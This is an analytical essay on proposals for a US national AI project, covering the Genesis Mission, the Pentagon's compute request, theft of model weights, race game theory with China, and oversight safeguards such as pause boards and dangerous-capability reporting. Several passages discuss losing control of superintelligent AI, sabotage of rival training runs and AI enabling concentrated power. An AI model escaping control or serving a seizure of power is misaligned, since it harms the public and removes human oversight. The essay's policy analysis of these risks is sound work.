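The American programme closest to a national AI project is mostly about science. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, decades of federal research data and AI models on one platform. Researchers are to train models for fields such as fusion and materials, and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. The order also covers national security, since the department maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

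Companies including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to take part. They bring general-purpose models and chips, while the government chooses the problems and controls the data. This division makes sense because no company would gather 50 years of nuclear test results, and laboratories lack the money to compete with OpenAI.

Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026. It is a task force that will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This makes it less of a development project than its name suggests. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump had met the heads of the largest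 AI companies the week before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. That he chose the national intelligence director to lead it suggests that the White House sees advanced AI as a security matter.

### Government-owned computing in the 2027 budget

The largest American proposal for state ownership is the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing. According to the Department of War, the money would pay for regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, a "strategic training core", and small computing units in containers for use near the front. However, some of it would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

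A Pentagon official, quoted by FedScoop, called the plan an investment in "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure" that would increase federal buying power. Another official told DefenseScoop that the centres would support AI across the federal government as well as in the armed forces.

Owning chips saves the government money only if they are busy enough. Suppose a chip costs $1.50 an hour to own, idle or not, including purchase, power and staff, and a cloud company rents out the same chip for $2.50 per hour of use. Owning is then cheaper if the chip is in use more than 60 percent of the time. An agency that needs 1,000 chips at its busiest hour but only 300 on average would pay $1,500 an hour to own all 1,000, or an average of $750 an hour to rent only what it uses. If ten such agencies have different busy hours, they might manage with 4,000 shared chips. Owning those would cost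 $6,000 an hour, compared with $7,500 to rent the 3,000 in use on average.

Pooling is therefore the best argument for the plan, and it fits the Pentagon's complaint about scattered clusters. But networks at different classification levels cannot easily share chips, which would reduce the savings. For secret work, a cloud company may insist on a fixed payment for a dedicated building, in which case the government would pay for idle chips whether or not it owned them.

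Congress will probably not approve most of the money, because it depended on the reconciliation bill. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a reconciliation bill of the planned $350 billion was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Beinart reported that Senator Chris Coons expects the final defence budget to be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion requested. The White House sent Congress an emergency request in June, mostly to cover the war with Iran, but it is no substitute. Lackey notes that it included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without specifying what that would buy.

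### How large a national project would be

Supporters of a central project usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. The Congressional Research Service found in 2009 that each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its most expensive year.

The Manhattan Project spent about $940 million in 1944 and Apollo about $3 billion in 1966, or roughly $18 billion and $30 billion today when adjusted for inflation. Measured as a share of GDP, the equivalent is much larger because the economy has grown. The Senate Appropriations Committee calculates that its $1.07 trillion defence bill equals 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion. A comparable national effort at 0.4 percent of GDP would cost about $133 billion a year.

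The $46 billion request is therefore larger than either programme's peak-year spending after adjusting for inflation, but only about a third as large relative to the economy. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* also describes it as a multi-year investment. If the Pentagon spent it evenly over four years, it would spend $11.5 billion a year, an amount that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest in less than six days.

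Those four companies plan to invest about $740 billion in 2026, more than five times the $133 billion. Matching them would take 2.2 percent of GDP, or more than two-thirds of the Senate's defence bill. In 1944 no company was building atomic bombs, so the government could lead with a fairly small share of national income. An AI project on the same scale would start well behind the private sector unless it took over the companies' chips and staff.

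### Systems with only one buyer

The Department of War justifies its request for investment fund money by arguing that some technologies "have long development cycles" but greatly benefit the economy and national security in the long term. Private investors may not wait that long.

This is a sound argument for publicly funding systems that only the armed forces buy. The state doesn't need to own them, because a grant towards development can be enough. It is a weak argument for a government to build a general-purpose model, since investors are already paying for several.

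State ownership is more useful where a supplier might stop making something the armed forces need. For those systems, owning the labels, training code and weights probably matters more than who employs the engineers, because ownership would let another contractor take over.

### Protecting the weights

The best-known argument for a central project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI companies cannot protect their weights and research secrets from Chinese intelligence, and that these will become the country's most important secrets. He expects the government to take charge between late 2026 and 2028 and move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site. The companies might remain formally private, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

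To support the first step of this argument, Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without their government's help. Companies can't run a foreign intelligence service to learn who is trying to steal the weights, or investigate their employees as thoroughly as the government does.

The government could, however, help AI companies without owning them. It already sets security rules for contractors that design secret aircraft, clears their staff and warns them about spies. It could do the same for AI companies while leaving them to decide what to build and sell.

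A single project should reduce theft by leaving fewer targets. Suppose five companies have equally good models, and a foreign service has a 20 percent chance of stealing each one. It then has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one, so a single project would be safer if its chance of theft were below 67 percent. But a rival would direct all its efforts at that project, and a merged model containing every company's best ideas would be worth more to steal. Government secrecy also fails at times. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy.

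### Secret data and military advantage

A model that learns from secret data must be trained where the state can protect that data. The Genesis Mission applies this argument to federal research, and Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence branch, applied it to intercepted Arabic calls. This is a stronger argument for secure sites than for state ownership, because contractors such as Leidos already run accredited facilities. A national laboratory is the natural choice for the most sensitive work because its staff have clearances and know the subject.

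Military advantage may not depend on controlling the general model. The atomic bomb was unusual in that enriched uranium had almost no civilian market, so the government owned nearly every step from ore to weapon. Most weapons combine ordinary products with a few secret ones. A stealth bomber, for example, needs electricity, steel and commercial software, and the secrets are mainly in its shape, coating and electronics. If a language model is like electricity in this respect, the armed forces can buy it like everyone else and keep their plans, data and connected tools secret.

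That comparison works less well for a model that is dangerous without any military additions. If a model can break into networks or design a pathogen when asked, people can misuse it without secret data or special tools. The more a general model can do alone, the more it resembles the bomb, and the stronger the case for some state control over who gets it.

### A discovery in private hands

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), both companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones,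 had urged a faster move to newer cryptography. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies would not publish their methods and would switch their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027.

For some time, employees of two private companies knew how to attack systems that governments, banks and armed forces rely on. A foreign intelligence service would have paid a great deal for that knowledge, or for the weights of the models that produced it. The public also received conflicting warnings, which unsettled markets for a week before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

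The case is also evidence that a government can learn of such a discovery without owning the company that makes it. In their statement, the companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. Because two companies had found the weaknesses independently, a third organisation elsewhere could find them too, so both companies had good reason to warn people quickly.

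A state laboratory might have had less reason to disclose a weakness. An intelligence agency can use one to read other people's messages, so it benefits from each month the weakness stays secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers obtained the agency's tool and published it in 2017, and criminals or hostile states then used it in attacks that shut down hospital computers in Britain. GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for more than two decades.

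But the government still influenced what the public learned in December, and outsiders can't tell whether the timing mainly suited internet users or the intelligence agencies. A law requiring companies to report such findings would end the dependence on their goodwill and be much easier to introduce than a state takeover.

### Public authority and private power

Aschenbrenner also objects to company executives controlling a technology that could decide wars. An elected president answers to voters, and armed forces have a chain of command, laws and long experience of controlling dangerous weapons. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in 2026 that it might be better if AGI were a government project. His remark is notable because he would lose a lot of power if that happened, though OpenAI has continued to develop its models privately.

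In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall suggests that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with allies able to buy in, may become necessary if AGI threatens the constitutional order or the system of checks and balances. He says libertarians like himself would hate even to consider nationalisation.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued against a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), mainly because it would concentrate power. When several companies develop AI, no single group has the best models to itself. Companies compete for customers, staff can leave for a rival, and the government can regulate all of them. A central project would combine the strongest AI with the state's legal and military power, and few people outside it would be able to resist its misuse. Forethought was uncertain about many of the other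 effects.

The Manhattan Project is a poor model of accountability. Most members of Congress voted to fund it without knowing what the money was for. Harry Truman, who had been vice president, received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, nearly two weeks after becoming president. In 1946 Congress moved atomic energy to a civilian commission and set up its own committee to oversee it. Public authority can therefore become accountable, but in this case most of the oversight came after the United States had built and used the bomb.

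A president who misused a secret AI project would depend less on officers to carry out orders, because the system could do some of their work. Voters might find out only at the next election, if then. A company's executives are less accountable to the public, but they can't command an army, and a court can order them to hand over documents. The argument from public authority is convincing for laws that bind all the companies, but much less so for a project that only a few cleared officials can examine.

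### Caution and the race with China

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to authorise the executive branch to sign broad multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies the highest priority rating. The Commission argued for the program on the grounds of speed, but other supporters of a central project hope it would be more careful than companies racing each other.

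Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor, and both are about a year ahead of China. If the leader pauses for more than two months to fix a safety problem, it loses first place. If the American companies were merged into a single project, it would have no domestic competitor and could in principle pause for almost a year. But the merger might use up four months of that lead, and China might respond by speeding up and reduce it by another five. The project could then pause for three months, only one more than the leading company could.

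The biggest drawback of a state-sponsored AI system may be the difficulty of hiring and keeping researchers. According to the think tank MacroPolo, researchers who took their first degree in China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more than those who took theirs in America. Many of them could not get a security clearance. Other researchers would leave because they dislike military work or want to publish. A contractor-run laboratory could offer better pay than the civil service but would struggle to match the shares that companies give their staff. Work would also slow down if engineers in different security compartments couldn't discuss the same bug.

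Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give one country decisive military power, its rivals have a strong motive to attack before it succeeds. Losing control of such a powerful technology would also be a disaster for the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too.

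Suppose the United States and China each value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because of the risk of losing control of the AI. If p is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is therefore better if p is above one half. A public American race for AGI would lower China's estimate of p, and China's response would lower America's.

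The result depends on the invented values. If Washington thinks it can control the system and rates racing alone at 5, it should race whatever China does. Each government also needs a way to check on the other. The disagreement about a central project is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence would be to its makers and whether inspectors could verify an agreement.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any country that tries to dominate through AI risks sabotage by its rivals, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the worst case bomb the data centres. A Manhattan Project-style effort would be difficult to hide because satellites can observe the enormous buildings and power supplies it would need.

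Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that mutual threats of sabotage would stay stable. Each country would have to track the others' progress and remain able to stop them. This may be possible while training takes many thousands of chips in one place, but better methods could make projects smaller and easier to hide.

They also compare a US national project with the present light regulation of private companies, and think both carry a high risk of losing control of AI. They rate a national project better on misuse by criminals and terrorists, because fewer people would have the model weights, but worse on war and the danger of a lasting authoritarian regime. These ratings are judgements by researchers who want an international halt, so they are of little use as measurements. Even so, researchers this worried about AI do not expect a government race to be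 safer overall than a commercial one.

Beall wants export controls, faster military adoption and missile defences, but also proposes a "grand bargain" with China, arguing that neither country can reliably steer very advanced AI. A central project might help with such a bargain if it gave Washington one body that could promise to stop development and let inspectors in, but it would make matters worse if Beijing took it as proof that America meant to win.

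### Safeguards for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance to propose seven safeguards that would make a central project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable. The first safeguard is a system for getting bad news to those in charge. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (every quarter, for example), whenever they increased computing power by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones.

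The choice of factor considerably affects the number of reports. The proposal compares three companies' safety frameworks, under which OpenAI tested models at every doubling of effective computing (a measure that includes better algorithms), Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

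Urgent warnings would travel on a network modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff with safety concerns could raise them through a separate dissent channel, where someone else would argue their case to keep them anonymous. Leaders would have to resolve the complaint, and whistleblowers would have stronger legal protection.

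The other six safeguards deal mostly with what happens after a warning. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive argument for safety before each new stage. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to forbid the training of a new model. Internal auditors would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Another group would prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a foreign attack or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The project would also develop ways to verify international agreements and set limits on how far AI could speed up its own research.

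These measures assume that testers can recognise a dangerous ability before it causes harm. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that evaluation methods are immature, and recommends setting reporting thresholds well below the level that would trigger a pause. The measures also assume that leaders would give up the goal of building AGI quickly if the evidence went against them. That would be very hard for a president who had spent $133 billion a year trying to beat China.

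The board is the most important safeguard and the most exposed to politics. Congress can give it a legal veto, but it also needs staff, access to secret work and members who do not fear dismissal. Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilian posts, although that office also has legal powers. If the project had absorbed the companies, most people qualified to sit on the board would have worked for the project or be hoping to.
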